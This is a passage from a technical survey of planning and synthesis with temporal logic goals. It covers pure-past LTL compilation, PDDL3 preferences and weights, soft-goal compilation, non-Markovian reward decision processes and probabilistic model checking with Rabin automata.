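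The automaton therefore has to be deterministic. (Camacho and colleagues' exponential encoding meets this requirement without building a deterministic automaton, since the set of facts that are true at any moment acts as a single deterministic state.) As in Pnueli and Rosner's method for LTL, translating the formula and making the automaton deterministic can each cause exponential growth. De Giacomo and Rubin then form the product with the domain and solve it as a game, working backwards from the product's accepting states. They repeatedly add every state in which some action leads into the set whatever its outcome, until nothing changes. A strong plan exists exactly if the set then contains the initial state. For strong-cyclic plans, an action qualifies if all its outcomes stay in a region from which the goal remains reachable and at least one of them brings the goal closer.

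For both kinds of plan, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the temporal goal formula. It is EXPTIME-complete in the size of the domain, which is no worse than for ordinary FOND planning.

De Giacomo and Rubin also give a task on which any successful policy needs that much memory. The environment writes out blocks of n bits, then a marker, then one more block, and the controller has to report whether the last block appeared before the marker. The length of a formula for this task grows only with n². But the controller must remember which of the 2^n possible blocks it has seen, and there are 2^(2^n) possible sets of blocks. For five-bit blocks, that is more than four billion sets. Robots will rarely need to do this task, and De Giacomo and Rubin point out that many formulas in practical use have small deterministic automata.

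### Goals that look backwards

Pure-past LTL (PPLTL) can express the same properties of finite traces as LTLf, but its operators look back from the current state:

- Y φ, "yesterday", is true if there was a previous step and φ was true then.
- φ S ψ, "since", is true if ψ is true now or was true earlier, and φ has been true at every step after that.
- O φ, "once", is true if φ is true now or was true earlier.
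- H φ, "historically", is true if φ is true now and was true at every earlier step.

A trace satisfies a PPLTL formula if the formula is true at its last position. The robot's task becomes

O(b ∧ O a) ∧ H ¬c.

At some point the robot was in b, by then it had been in a, and it has never been in c.

Nobody has to guess about the past. To find out whether O a is true now, it is enough to know whether a is true now and whether O a was true one step ago:

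O a ≡ a ∨ Y(O a).

Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*, built a compiler called Plan4Past on this equivalence. For the subformula O a, it adds one fact that stores the value of Y(O a) and is false at the start. It also adds a rule that makes O a true whenever a or the stored fact is true. Every action then receives the same extra effect, which copies the present value of O a into the stored fact for the next step. On the route from the corridor to a, back to the corridor and into b, the values are:

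| Robot's position | Stored fact Y(O a) | O a |
|---|---|---|
| corridor | false | false |
| a | false | true |
| corridor | true | true |
| b | true | true |

The full task needs two more stored facts, one for O(b ∧ O a) and one for O c, because H ¬c is equivalent to ¬O c. The planning goal is that O(b ∧ O a) is true and O c is false. In general, Plan4Past adds no actions and stores at most one fact for each temporal operator in the formula, so the number of new facts is at most linear in the formula's length. With k stored facts there are at most 2^k combinations, so a PPLTL formula needs a deterministic automaton of only singly exponential size. The planner computes only the combinations it reaches during search.

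Bonassi and colleagues tested Plan4Past on 152 problems against two compilers for LTLf, one by Baier and McIlraith and one published by Torres and Baier in 2015. Torres and Baier's compiler keeps the encoding small by adding artificial actions that update the automaton. All three passed their output to the same planner, LAMA, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. Plan4Past solved 122 problems, Baier and McIlraith's compiler 80, and Torres and Baier's 48. On one older set of problems, artificial actions made up 94.3 per cent of the plans found using Torres and Baier's compiler. The gap was widest on a new set of 21 blocks-world problems, in which towers had to appear in a given order. Plan4Past solved all 21, and the other two compilers solved one each.

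The comparison somewhat favours Plan4Past. Bonassi and colleagues wrote the harder goals in PPLTL and then found LTLf equivalents, so these were goals that are natural to express in terms of the past. They also left out one family of Torres and Baier's older LTLf problems, which had nested "until" operators, because they found no easy way to translate it into PPLTL.

They then adapted the encoding to nondeterministic actions. In *FOND Planning for Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic Goals* (2023), by Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues, it solved 252 of 333 problems, while Camacho and colleagues' compiler solved 166 using the same planner. The older compiler was ahead for roughly the first 30 seconds of running time, and it did better on goals such as "complete at least one of these tasks". The formula for such a goal may be long even though its automaton is tiny, and Plan4Past works from the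 text of the formula, so it cannot benefit from the small automaton.

The user can no longer write goals looking forwards, but this matters little for common patterns. For instance, "every a is followed by b" is G(a → F b) in LTLf and (¬a S b) ∨ H ¬a in PPLTL, which is true if either b has occurred with no a after it or a has never occurred. Bonassi and colleagues give similar translations for the patterns in PDDL3, a planning language in which a plan may also break temporal constraints for a penalty. But the best general translation known between the two logics takes triply exponential time, and in 2023 no tool performed it. Bonassi and colleagues translated their test goals by hand and checked by computer that both versions had the same minimal automaton.

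For some goals, even the shortest translation from LTLf to PPLTL is long. Recognising a repeated block requires an automaton with at least 2^(2^n) states, and a PPLTL formula of length m corresponds to an automaton with at most about 2^m states. A PPLTL formula for this task must therefore have length on the order of 2^n, while the LTLf formula grows with n². PPLTL reduces the computation needed for planning by requiring the user to spell out in the formula details that the automaton construction would otherwise derive from LTLf.

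### Planning and synthesis as one problem

Strong FOND planning is much like reactive synthesis, because the robot chooses an action, an adversary chooses the outcome, and the robot must win in every case. De Giacomo and Rubin give translations in both directions. To turn planning into LTLf synthesis, they write the actions' preconditions and effects as formulas, which takes only polynomial space. To turn synthesis into planning, they build a domain in which every action is always available and can have any outcome, so that only the goal restricts what happens. For a bus arbiter, the actions would be the possible settings of the grants, and any combination of requests could arrive after each action.

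Strong-cyclic planning corresponds to synthesis over infinite traces, because a finite trace can't show whether the environment is fair. In 2019 Camacho, Meghyn Bienvenu and McIlraith similarly related a wider range of planning problems with LTL goals to synthesis by treating them as two-player games.

The two fields can therefore share algorithms, but how the problem is written still matters. A planner receives the model of the world separately from the goal, and the complexity is doubly exponential only in the goal. Combining both into one formula hides this difference. It also requires care with formulas of the form "if the environment behaves like this, the goal is reached", because a controller may be able to satisfy them by making the "if" part false.

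Recent synthesis tools try to extend the convenience of finite automata to systems that never stop. A logic called LTLf+, which Benjamin Aminof and colleagues published in 2025, takes an ordinary LTLf formula Φ and states which beginnings of an infinite trace must satisfy it. There are four choices: at least one beginning (∃Φ), every beginning (∀Φ), infinitely many (∀∃Φ), or all but finitely many (∃∀Φ). Combined with "and", "or" and "not", these express everything that LTL can. If the robot with a, b and c never switches off, its task becomes

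∃ F(a ∧ F b) ∧ ∀ G ¬c.

This formula is an *obligation* because it uses only ∃ and ∀. Patrolling a room forever needs ∀∃, so it is not an obligation. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues, 2026) notes that 25 of the 55 patterns in a well-known catalogue of specifications are obligations.

Their method builds a finite automaton for each Φ and changes what happens in certain states. For ∃Φ, a run that reaches an accepting state stays there, because one good beginning is enough. For ∀Φ, a run that reaches a rejecting state stays there, because one bad beginning is too many. The combined automaton is *weak*, meaning that no loop contains both accepting and rejecting states, so every infinite run eventually settles among states of one kind. The four-state automaton for a, b and c already has this property, since a run that leaves one of its states never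 returns.

Games on weak automata can be solved in time linear in their size, while the standard algorithms for Büchi games take quadratic time. But building the automaton can still take doubly exponential time. De Giacomo and colleagues extended an existing tool, LydiaSyft+, and tested it on a laptop with families of formulas. They report performance comparable to LTLf synthesis and describe the experiments as a proof of concept. The linear-time algorithm was awkward to implement because the tool first had to convert its compact representation of the game into a single large one, and this conversion became the main bottleneck.

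*Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) deals with goals that arrive while the controller is running. Suppose the robot has visited a when its user also asks for a visit to room d. Progression, the procedure TLPlan used to prune plans, reduces the old task to what remains of it, F b ∧ G ¬c. The synthesiser then looks for a strategy for F b ∧ G ¬c ∧ F d from the robot's present position. The paper proves that this problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary LTLf synthesis. Progressed formulas can become exponentially longer than the originals, but this does not make the running time triply exponential, because each progressed formula describes a state that the original formula's deterministic automaton already had.

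## PDDL3: temporal constraints a plan may break at a price

The planners described so far reject any plan that breaks a temporal goal, but many goals are only preferences. A haulage firm would like its trucks to be clean at the end of the day, but it would not cancel a delivery to keep a truck clean. Alfonso Gerevini and Derek Long designed PDDL3 to add such preferences to PDDL, the standard input language of automated planners. The fifth International Planning Competition introduced the new version in 2006 because the organisers wanted to compare planners by the quality of their plans. Earlier competitions had compared them mainly by speed.

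### A fixed list of constraints

Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, gave users a short list of trajectory constraints rather than the whole of temporal logic. A trajectory constraint is a condition on the whole sequence of states a plan passes through. Five of them have no numeric time bounds. In the table, φ W ψ ("weak until") means that φ stays true until ψ is true, or for the rest of the trace if ψ never is.

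| Constraint | Meaning | LTL formula |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ is true in every state | G φ |
| sometime φ | φ is true in at least one state | F φ |
| sometime-after φ ψ | Whenever φ is true, ψ is true then or later | G(φ → F ψ) |
| sometime-before φ ψ | ψ is true at some point before φ first is | ¬φ W (ψ ∧ ¬φ) |
| at-most-once φ | φ is true during at most one unbroken stretch | G(φ → (φ W G ¬φ)) |

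Under at-most-once, a truck that waits in a city for five steps has visited it once. Gerevini and Long's formula for this constraint uses an ordinary "until", so it wrongly rejects a plan that ends while the condition φ is still true, although their definition in terms of states accepts it. The other constraints refer to time. For example, always-within can require that whenever a rover's energy falls below 5, the rover is at a charging point within 10 time units.

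Users cannot nest these operators, so F(a ∧ F b), which requires the robot to visit a and later b, has no direct translation. The obvious substitutes are both stricter. Combining "sometime b" with "sometime-before b a" forbids the robot from passing through b on its way to a. Combining "sometime a" with "sometime-after a b" forbids it from returning to a and ending there.

Gerevini and Long also left out the "next" operator, which TLPlan's control rules depended on. In PDDL several actions can run at once, so the next state may differ only because an unrelated truck has moved. Gerevini and Long wanted constraints that describe good plans, and control knowledge was a secondary use.

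### What a weight means

Each constraint can be hard, in which case every valid plan must satisfy it, or it can be a preference. A plan may break a preference, but the user can put a price on doing so in the metric, the formula by which the planner compares plans. Suppose the robot must visit a and then b, as before, but staying out of c is now only a preference, p1, with a weight of 5. A second preference, p2, with a weight of 2, is to look in at room d at some point. The robot should minimise

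steps + 5 · violated(p1) + 2 · violated(p2).

There are three sensible plans. Plan C goes straight through c and takes 8 steps. Plan A takes the same route with a two-step side trip to d. Plan B avoids c by taking a 12-step route past d.

| Plan | Steps | Breaks | Total with weights 5 and 2 | Total with weights 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | p1 | 15 | 11 |
| B | 12 | nothing | 12 | 12 |
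| C | 8 | p1, p2 | 15 | 11 |

With the original weights, B is the best plan. If the user lowers the weight of p1 to 1, A and C tie for best and the robot goes through c. The best plan changes at a weight of 2, because B is two steps longer than A.

A weight of 5 thus means "stay out of c unless that takes more than five extra steps", so the robot's behaviour depends on the floor plan as well as the weight. If someone blocks a corridor and the long way round grows to 16 steps, A and C become optimal at the same weight, although the user's opinion of c has not changed. If she wants the robot never to enter c, she needs a hard constraint, and then the planner finds no plan when the only route leads through c.

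The penalty also depends on how violations are counted. A plan breaks "always not in c" only once, however many times the robot crosses c, so later crossings add no penalty. To penalize every crossing, the user can attach the preference to the precondition of the move action, where each violation counts separately. Similarly, if one preference is that all tourists visit Paris, leaving out ten of them adds the same penalty as leaving out one. Placing "for every tourist" outside the preference makes the penalty proportional to the number who miss Paris.

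Even the weights PDDL3's designers chose have consequences that are hard to see. In one of Gerevini and Long's examples, somebody has three jobs to finish and would also like a coffee break, preferably a sociable one, and time to review a paper. Each hour adds 5 to a plan's score, missing all the extras adds 7, and lower scores are better. A four-hour plan with no extras therefore scores 27 and beats an eight-hour plan with all of them, which scores 40. Including all the extras improves the score only if they add less than 1.4 hours to the plan.

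*Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) gives the weights from a competition problem in which trucks buy goods at markets and take them to a depot. Three preferences with weights 12, 10 and 8 are meant to make the planner store as much of each product as it can, up to four units. The formulas work out to a penalty of 30 for storing nothing, then 12, 10, 8 and 0 for one to four units. Each extra unit lowers the penalty, as intended, but the second and third lower it by only 2 points each, while the fourth lowers it by 8.

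### Planners that choose what to give up

With n preferences, there are 2^n sets a plan might satisfy, and a planner doesn't know in advance which sets are possible or how much each would take to achieve. YochanPS, one of the planners in the 2006 competition, picked a set during the search and then treated it as an ordinary goal. *A Heuristic Search Approach to Planning with Temporally Extended Preferences*, by Baier, Bacchus and McIlraith, describes HPlan-P, which avoided choosing a set.

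HPlan-P extends TLPlan, whose pruning does not estimate how hard a formula will be to satisfy later. HPlan-P first uses Baier and McIlraith's automata to turn each temporal preference into a condition on the last state. If a preference applies to every package, HPlan-P uses one automaton and records each package's current state in it, because writing out a separate formula for every package can make the problem exponentially larger.

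It then estimates how easily each preference can be met. Starting from the current state, it builds a series of relaxed states, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, by applying all available actions at once and ignoring everything they make false. A fact that first appears at a greater depth is probably harder to achieve. If M(sᵢ) is the value of the metric in the relaxed state at depth i, one of HPlan-P's estimates is

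D(r) = M(s₀) + Σᵢ (M(sᵢ₊₁) − M(sᵢ)) · rⁱ,

where r is between 0 and 1. Suppose two preferences with weights 5 and 2 are both unmet, so that M(s₀) = 7. The cheaper one becomes achievable at depth 1 and the other at depth 3. With r = 0.5, the estimate is 7 − 2 − 5 · 0.25 = 3.75. The planner counts on the easy preference in full and on the distant one for only a quarter of its weight, though a heavy preference still attracts it from far away.

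Each time HPlan-P finds a plan, it searches for a better one. It discards any partial plan that could not beat the best plan so far, even by satisfying every preference that can still be satisfied. This pruning never rules out a better plan as long as satisfying more preferences cannot make the metric worse.

SGPlan, by Chih-Wei Hsu, Benjamin Wah and colleagues, instead divided the problem into smaller ones, solved each by heuristic search, and adjusted the partial plans until they fitted together.

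### The 2006 competition

The competition had 978 problems in 36 versions of seven domains (Gerevini 2006, *5th International Planning Competition*). Four of its six categories tested PDDL3: preferences about the final state, preferences about the trajectory, hard constraints with numbers and time, and a mixture of these features. Planners that did not guarantee optimal plans had 30 minutes per problem. The organisers ranked these planners in each domain by the number of problems solved and the quality of the plans, with speed as a secondary measure.

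At the fifth International Planning Competition (IPC-5), SGPlan took all 19 first places in the four PDDL3 categories and won the prize for best overall performance. HPlan-P came second in all five domains with trajectory preferences. But only 5 of the 12 competing planners could handle PDDL3 features, so SGPlan had few rivals. The organisers warned on the competition's *Results, Evaluation and Awards of the Deterministic Part of IPC-5* page that other criteria could produce other rankings.

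### Soft goals as ordinary costs

The competition encouraged researchers to build special planners for preferences. In *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (2009), Keyder and Geffner proved that preferences about the last state, which they call soft goals, don't require such planners. After a simple translation, any planner that can minimise total action cost can solve these problems.

The translation adds an action called *end*, after which no ordinary action is possible. For each soft goal p with weight u(p), it also adds a new hard goal p′ and two ways to achieve it after *end*. The action *collect(p)* is free but requires p to be true. The action *forgo(p)* requires p to be false and costs u(p). Every complete plan must use exactly one of the two for each soft goal, so its total cost is

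cost of the original plan + sum of u(p) over the soft goals it misses.

Keyder and Geffner define a plan's utility as the total weight of the soft goals it achieves minus its cost. In the new problem, a plan's cost is the total weight of all the soft goals minus this utility. Since that total is the same for every plan, the plan with the lowest cost in the new problem has the highest utility in the original.

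The translation also works for p1 and p2 once an automaton has turned each into a fact about the last state. Plan A then ends with *forgo(p1)* and *collect(p2)*, and its cost is 10 + 5 + 0 = 15, as before.

Keyder and Geffner tested the translation mainly on problems from the 2008 competition. Of 180 problems that called for optimal plans, the best planner with built-in soft goals solved 71, while an ordinary cost-minimising planner solved 78 of the translated versions. Among planners that don't guarantee optimal plans, LAMA found the best plan, or tied for best, on 97 of 110 translated problems (according to the paper's table; its text gives 98). MIPS-XXL did so on 34 of the originals and SGPlan on 10. LAMA had won the main track for such planners in 2008, so some of its lead is due to the planner rather than the translation.

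In an earlier comparison by J. Benton and colleagues, planners with built-in support for soft goals had done better. Keyder and Geffner attribute that result partly to a poor heuristic, which led the cost-based planner to forgo every soft goal, and partly to the lack of a fixed order for the *collect* and *forgo* actions that end a plan. With ten soft goals, those actions can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, each giving a version of the same plan. Keyder and Geffner fix the order in advance, which leaves one version.

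Later work made the automata unnecessary as well. *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata* (Percassi and Gerevini, 2019) extended the approach to all PDDL3 trajectory preferences that do not involve numeric time. Bonassi and colleagues, who built Plan4Past, published compilations for PDDL3's hard constraints in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Their method uses each action's effects to determine when the action would make a constraint's condition true or false. For "always not in c", the compilation only has to forbid moves into c and needs no extra fact. The 2024 version also handles constraints with deadlines by translating them for planners that can reason about numbers.

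### Ranking wishes without numbers

Other researchers doubted that users could supply sensible weights. Tran Cao Son and Enrico Pontelli proposed a language in which the user lists temporal wishes in order of importance. The planner compares two plans on the first wish, then on the second if they tie, and so on. If p1 comes before p2, then B is better than A and A is better than C, however long the plans are. The user doesn't have to say how many steps p1 is worth, but because she can't, she has no way to ask the robot to give up a wish that would take an absurd number of steps.

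A different problem arises when the user has not ranked her wishes against each other. If she wants both p1 and p2, and one plan satisfies only p1 while another satisfies only p2, the plans are incomparable in Son and Pontelli's language. In 2006, Meghyn Bienvenu, Christian Fritz and Sheila McIlraith avoided this by having the user label alternatives with values from a single ordered scale, which may consist of words such as "good" and "poor". This makes any two plans comparable, but the user has to decide whether a "good" dinner is as good as a "good" journey. Unless she replaces the words with numbers, she also cannot say how many small disappointments outweigh a large one.

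Weights can reproduce a strict ranking when the number of preferences is known. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, breaking the first preference adds a larger penalty than breaking the other two together. Making a preference outrank a quantity such as fuel or time is harder. Gerevini and Long point out that its weight would have to exceed any amount a plan might use, which the user may not know. They suggest adding 1 − 1/t to the metric, where t is the plan's duration. For durations of at least 1, this term stays below 1, so time only breaks ties between plans that both satisfy or both break the preference. But the planner then has to optimise a nonlinear formula.

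Rankings are also useful when actions have several possible outcomes. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025), in *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, consider a list of LTLf objectives, each stricter than the one before. In their example, a robot starts in Office A and has to clean Office D. Cleaning Lab II as well would be better, and cleaning Lab II first would be best. The robot has to pass through security gates to reach the lab. The gates are open at the start, but the building manager may shut them at any time.

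If the robot goes to the lab first, it may be locked in and never reach Office D. So it should go through the other offices and clean D, which gives up the best outcome but guarantees the basic one. If the gates are still open, it should then go on to Lab II. A strategy computed for the first objective alone might stop after cleaning D, and one computed for the second alone might risk being locked in before cleaning D. De Giacomo and colleagues call a strategy *adaptive* if at every moment it guarantees the highest objective it can and, without endangering that guarantee, keeps open the highest further objective that a cooperative environment would allow.

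They prove that an adaptive strategy always exists and give an algorithm to find one. The problem is no harder than ordinary LTLf synthesis in the size of the objectives, and the running time grows only quadratically with their number. The strategy never gives up the guaranteed objective for a chance at a better one, even if the manager shuts the gates only once in a thousand days. The robot would need both probabilities and numerical rewards to weigh that risk against the value of a clean lab, and an MDP provides both.

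## Rewards for whole histories in known decision processes

In an MDP, the reward depends only on the current state and action. Suppose the owner of a robot that brings people coffee wants to reward a delivery only if somebody has asked for coffee and not yet received it. The state in which the robot hands over a cup may be the same whether or not anybody asked. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) solved this problem by attaching rewards to temporal formulas.

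They called their model a decision process with non-Markovian rewards (NMRDP). It has the states, actions and transition probabilities of an MDP, but its reward function takes the whole history s₀, …, sₙ. Since there are infinitely many histories, nobody can list a reward for each. The user instead writes a finite list of formulas φᵢ, each with a number rᵢ, and the reward at step n is

R(s₀, …, sₙ) = the sum of rᵢ over all formulas φᵢ that the history s₀, …, sₙ satisfies.

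The aim is still to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards, but the best action may now depend on the history too.

The formulas look backwards, with the same operators as PPLTL, so a reward can never depend on something that has yet to happen. The user still has to choose the formula carefully. If g means that some goal holds, there are at least three ways to reward it:

| Formula | States that earn the reward |
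|---|---|
| g | Every state in which g is true |
| O g | Every state from the first in which g is true |
| g ∧ ¬Y(O g) | Only the first state in which g is true |

The first formula gives the robot a reason to stay where g is true. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, reaching the goal for the first time is worth 10 under the second formula and 1 under the third.

### One bit of memory

Let c mean that somebody requests coffee at this step, and d that the robot delivers it. The owner's rule is a reward of 1 for

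d ∧ Y(¬d S c).

The robot is delivering coffee now, and at the previous step there had been a request with no delivery since. To evaluate this formula, the robot needs to remember only whether Y(¬d S c) is true. Call this bit m, for "a request was already pending". It is false at the start, and since ¬d S c is equivalent to c ∨ (¬d ∧ Y(¬d S c)), its next value is

m′ = c ∨ (¬d ∧ m).

Over four steps, the bit and the reward are:

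| Step | Event | m | Reward | m at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | request | false | 0 | true |
| 1 | none | true | 0 | true |
| 2 | delivery | true | 1 | false |
| 3 | delivery | false | 0 | false |

Steps 2 and 3 may have the same state s, but the pairs (s, true) and (s, false) differ, and the reward depends only on the pair. These pairs are the states of an ordinary MDP. An action that leads from s to s′ with probability p leads from (s, m) to (s′, m′) with the same probability, where m′ is the value that the update rule gives. An optimal policy for the pairs is also optimal for the original problem, as long as the robot keeps m up to date while it acts. (The bit records that a request is pending but not how many, so if two people ask before the robot arrives, one cup earns the only reward.)

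Standard methods can now calculate the value of each pair. Suppose the robot is in the kitchen, each attempt at a delivery takes one step and succeeds with probability 0.5, a failed attempt leaves it in the kitchen, and no more requests will come. With γ = 0.9, the value V of being there with a request pending satisfies

V = 0.9 · (0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · V),

which gives V ≈ 0.82. With no request pending, the value of being in the kitchen is 0. The original state had no single value, which is why these methods could not work on it directly.

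### Keeping the expanded model small

Bacchus and colleagues label each state with the truth values of the reward formulas' subformulas. This can create up to 2^L copies of each state, where L is the total length of the formulas. The standard methods of the time calculated a value for every state, so needless copies slowed them down.

Some rewards do need that much memory. To reward the robot whenever p was true exactly n steps ago, the model must record p for each of the last n steps. For n = 10, that means 1,024 copies of a state. Other rewards don't need all of the recorded history. The formula q ∧ YYp gives a reward when q is true now and p was true two steps ago. With only these two propositions there are four original states, and recording p for the last two steps gives four copies of each, or 16 in total. But when q is false there can be no reward now, so the value of p two steps ago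 doesn't matter. The two states where q is false therefore need only two copies each, which reduces the total to 12.

Bacchus and colleagues give two ways to remove unnecessary copies. One is to build the large model first and then merge equivalent states, as in minimising a finite automaton. The other uses regression, the reverse of progression. Given a formula and the current state, regression calculates what must have been true one step earlier for the formula to hold now. A preprocessor regresses the reward formulas through every possible transition until no new formulas appear, to determine which parts of the past can matter in each state. The expansion then produces a minimal model directly, but the preprocessing can take exponentially many rounds. They suggest trying regression first and returning to the full set of subformulas if a formula proves troublesome.

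A year later, in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997) proposed keeping the extra states but never listing them. They describe the MDP by its variables and add temporal variables such as m, which work like Plan4Past's stored facts. The solver represents policies and values as decision trees over these variables, and it can leave a variable out of any branch where it makes no difference. For example, the owner may reward deliveries made within five steps of an order, but in bad weather the risk of going out may outweigh the reward. The solver finds this while searching for the best policy, and can then ignore the order time in bad weather. The 1996 preprocessor has to track the order time anyway, because it prepares for every policy, including bad ones.

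### Building only the histories that the search reaches

Neither of these papers reported an implementation. The first implementation was NMRDPP, a program by Sylvie Thiébaux and her colleagues that included the earlier methods and a new one of their own. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006) explain that they wanted to use heuristic searches such as LAO\*, which start from the initial state and examine only the part of an MDP that promising policies reach. These searches gain little if a preprocessor has to go through all the states first.

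Their method uses formulas that look forwards and contain a special symbol, $, meaning "the reward arrives now". The coffee rule becomes

G(c → X(¬d W (d ∧ $))).

After each request, there is no delivery until one that brings the reward, if a delivery comes at all.

The planner progresses this formula through each state it reaches, as TLPlan does with control formulas. It first assumes no reward. If that makes the formula FALSE, the reward is due, so the planner grants it and progresses the formula again with $ true. After a request, the formula gains the conjunct ¬d W (d ∧ $). When the robot delivers, this conjunct would become FALSE without a reward, so the planner grants one and the conjunct disappears. A second delivery before another request doesn't make the formula FALSE, so it earns nothing. The formula thus alternates between two versions, which correspond to the two values of m.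 The planner creates each state-formula pair only when the search reaches it.

The resulting model is as small as possible for a planner that does not look ahead. If the office has permanently run out of coffee, the planner still tracks a request because it cannot detect that no delivery will follow. The 1996 preprocessor can detect this, and in the best case its model is exponentially smaller.

Formulas that look forwards can also express rules that make no sense as rewards. The formula X p → $ grants a reward now if p will be true at the next step, which the planner cannot yet know. The formula G(p → $) ∨ G(¬p → $) requires a reward either every time p is true or every time p is false, without settling which. Thiébaux and colleagues accept only *reward-normal* formulas, which have neither fault. They also leave out "eventually" and the negation of $. A program can decide whether a formula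 is reward-normal, but the test can take a lot of computation in the worst case, so NMRDPP instead stops with an error if a formula becomes FALSE even after the reward is given, a check that formulas about the past do not need.

### Comparing the methods

Thiébaux and colleagues compared the methods on random domains and on four artificial ones with propositions p₁ to pₙ, where n was at most 12. How rewards were given mattered more than how actions worked. In the table, "preprocessing" is the 1996 method with regression, "variables" is the 1997 method, and "progression" is their own. The second column gives the size of the smallest equivalent MDP divided by the size of the original, up to a constant factor.

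| What earns the reward | Growth | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All propositions true for the first time | constant | variables | preprocessing |
| p₁ to pₙ in sequence from the start | n | progression | variables |
| Some pᵢ, then pᵢ₊₁ at the next step | a power of n | variables | progression |
| All propositions true n steps ago | 2^n | variables | preprocessing |

The 1997 method was nearly always the fastest until it ran out of memory, which happened for larger n in the last row. In the first row, the fastest was a version that first computed which states were reachable. The simplest 1996 method, which labels states with all subformulas, was often ten times slower than preprocessing, and Thiébaux and colleagues dropped it from these comparisons.

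They also found a gap in the claim that preprocessing gives a minimal model. When they attached the same reward to each of n formulas, the preprocessed model grew in proportion to n, while progression gave a model at most three times the size of the original. Preprocessing, the older method, records which formula has just come true, even though this makes no difference when the rewards are equal.

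For rules of the form "after a request, reward the goal", progression did well when requests were rare or hard to bring about, because it does not track the goal until a request arrives. The 1997 method did better when the goal itself was hard to reach.

In the last test, a lift earned a reward of 50 for each passenger it brought to the right floor. Progression eventually became the fastest method, and it remained so when some passengers also wanted a non-stop trip or a companion. But each point on the graphs came from a single random problem, and all the methods could solve only very small problems. In 2000, a classical planner had already found optimal plans for 20 passengers and 40 floors in about 1,000 seconds on a much slower computer.

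NMRDPP could also use control formulas like TLPlan's. At the 2004 planning competition, where rewards did not depend on history, it reached the goal in every run of six blocks-world and delivery problems when it used control formulas, but could not attempt any of the six without them.

### Rewards in LTLf and LDLf

The $ symbol never caught on elsewhere. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, returned to standard logics, for which researchers already had automata constructions. LDLf extends LTLf with regular expressions, which describe patterns of steps. In LDLf the coffee rule is

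⟨true\*; c; (¬d)\*; d⟩ end.

The history consists of any number of steps, then a request, then any number of steps without a delivery, then a delivery. LDLf can also express rules that the earlier logics cannot, such as a reward after every even number of steps if p has been true throughout. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, as it is for LTLf.

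Their method builds a deterministic automaton for each reward formula, minimises it, and forms the product of these automata with the MDP. Whenever an automaton enters an accepting state, the robot receives the reward for that automaton's formula. To add a reward, the user adds one more automaton and leaves the others unchanged. Reward formulas are usually much smaller than the MDP, so minimising their automata before the search takes little computation. The search can still build the product as it goes.

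Brafman and colleagues prove that the expanded MDP is minimal if each automaton is, provided that the accepting states of different automata stay distinct. Under this condition, the MDP still makes needless distinctions between formulas with equal rewards. Even a single formula can produce an extra copy. If requests and deliveries never coincide, the automaton for the coffee rule has three states: *nothing pending*, *pending* and *just rewarded*. The first and last lead to the same future rewards, so the two values of the bit m are enough. Reward machines, which other researchers introduced for reinforcement learning in the same year, avoid the extra copy by attaching rewards to transitions.

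The robot receives these rewards at every step where its history so far satisfies the formula. With F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c, it receives a reward on completing the errand and another at every later step, as long as it stays out of c. To reward only the complete history, Brafman and colleagues add an action called *stop*, after which no other action is possible, and grant the rewards only once the robot has taken it. The paper contains no experiments and leaves reinforcement learning for future work.

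Learning methods could use the same memory unchanged, because the rule m′ = c ∨ (¬d ∧ m) contains no probabilities. A robot that can observe requests and deliveries can apply it in a building it has never seen. The same is true of an automaton that reads labels. But the value of 0.82 for the kitchen depended on knowing that half of all attempts succeed, and all the methods in this section start from such transition probabilities. A learner has to find state values from its own attempts, and each extra copy of a state adds another value to learn.

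## Maximising the probability of a temporal formula in a known decision process

An engineer who knows the transition probabilities can look directly for the policy most likely to satisfy her formula, without turning the formula into rewards. Suppose the robot must again satisfy F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c, but its first move may land it in c. A FOND planner can only report that no policy is certain to succeed. With the probabilities, a program can find the policy with the best chance of success and calculate that chance.

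The method comes from probabilistic model checking, the branch of verification that deals with partly random systems. Its main sources for MDPs are Luca de Alfaro's 1997 Stanford thesis and a 1998 paper by Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis. In verification, the policy often represents choices that the designer doesn't control, such as the order in which processes run, so the highest probability of an error is the worst case. The same calculation applies in robotics, where the policy controls the robot and the formula describes what should happen. *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011) adapted the method to robots with arbitrary LTL tasks.

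### Rabin automata and the product

The first step is to translate the formula into an automaton, which must be deterministic, as in FOND planning. Some formulas, such as FG p, have no deterministic Büchi automaton, so the method uses a Rabin automaton, which has a more flexible acceptance rule. The rule is a list of pairs (J, K) of sets of states, and a run is accepting if, for at least one pair, it visits J only finitely often and K infinitely often.

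A Rabin automaton for FG p needs only two states. It moves to *yes* when it reads a label containing p, and to *no* otherwise. With J = {*no*} and K = {*yes*}, it accepts exactly the traces on which p fails only finitely often. Büchi's rule could only require infinitely many visits to *yes*, which is the weaker condition GF p. Every LTL formula has a deterministic Rabin automaton.

The program then forms the product of the MDP and the automaton. This works as it did for the coffee robot, with the automaton's state q in place of the memory bit. Each product state is a pair (s, q), and q changes when the automaton reads the label of the next MDP state.

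### Where a robot can stay forever

Whether a run satisfies the formula now depends on which product states it visits infinitely often. To find suitable sets of states, the program looks for end components. An end component is a set of product states, with some allowed actions for each, such that no allowed action can lead out of the set and the allowed actions can lead from any state in it to any other. It is *accepting* if, for some Rabin pair, it contains no state from J and at least one from K.

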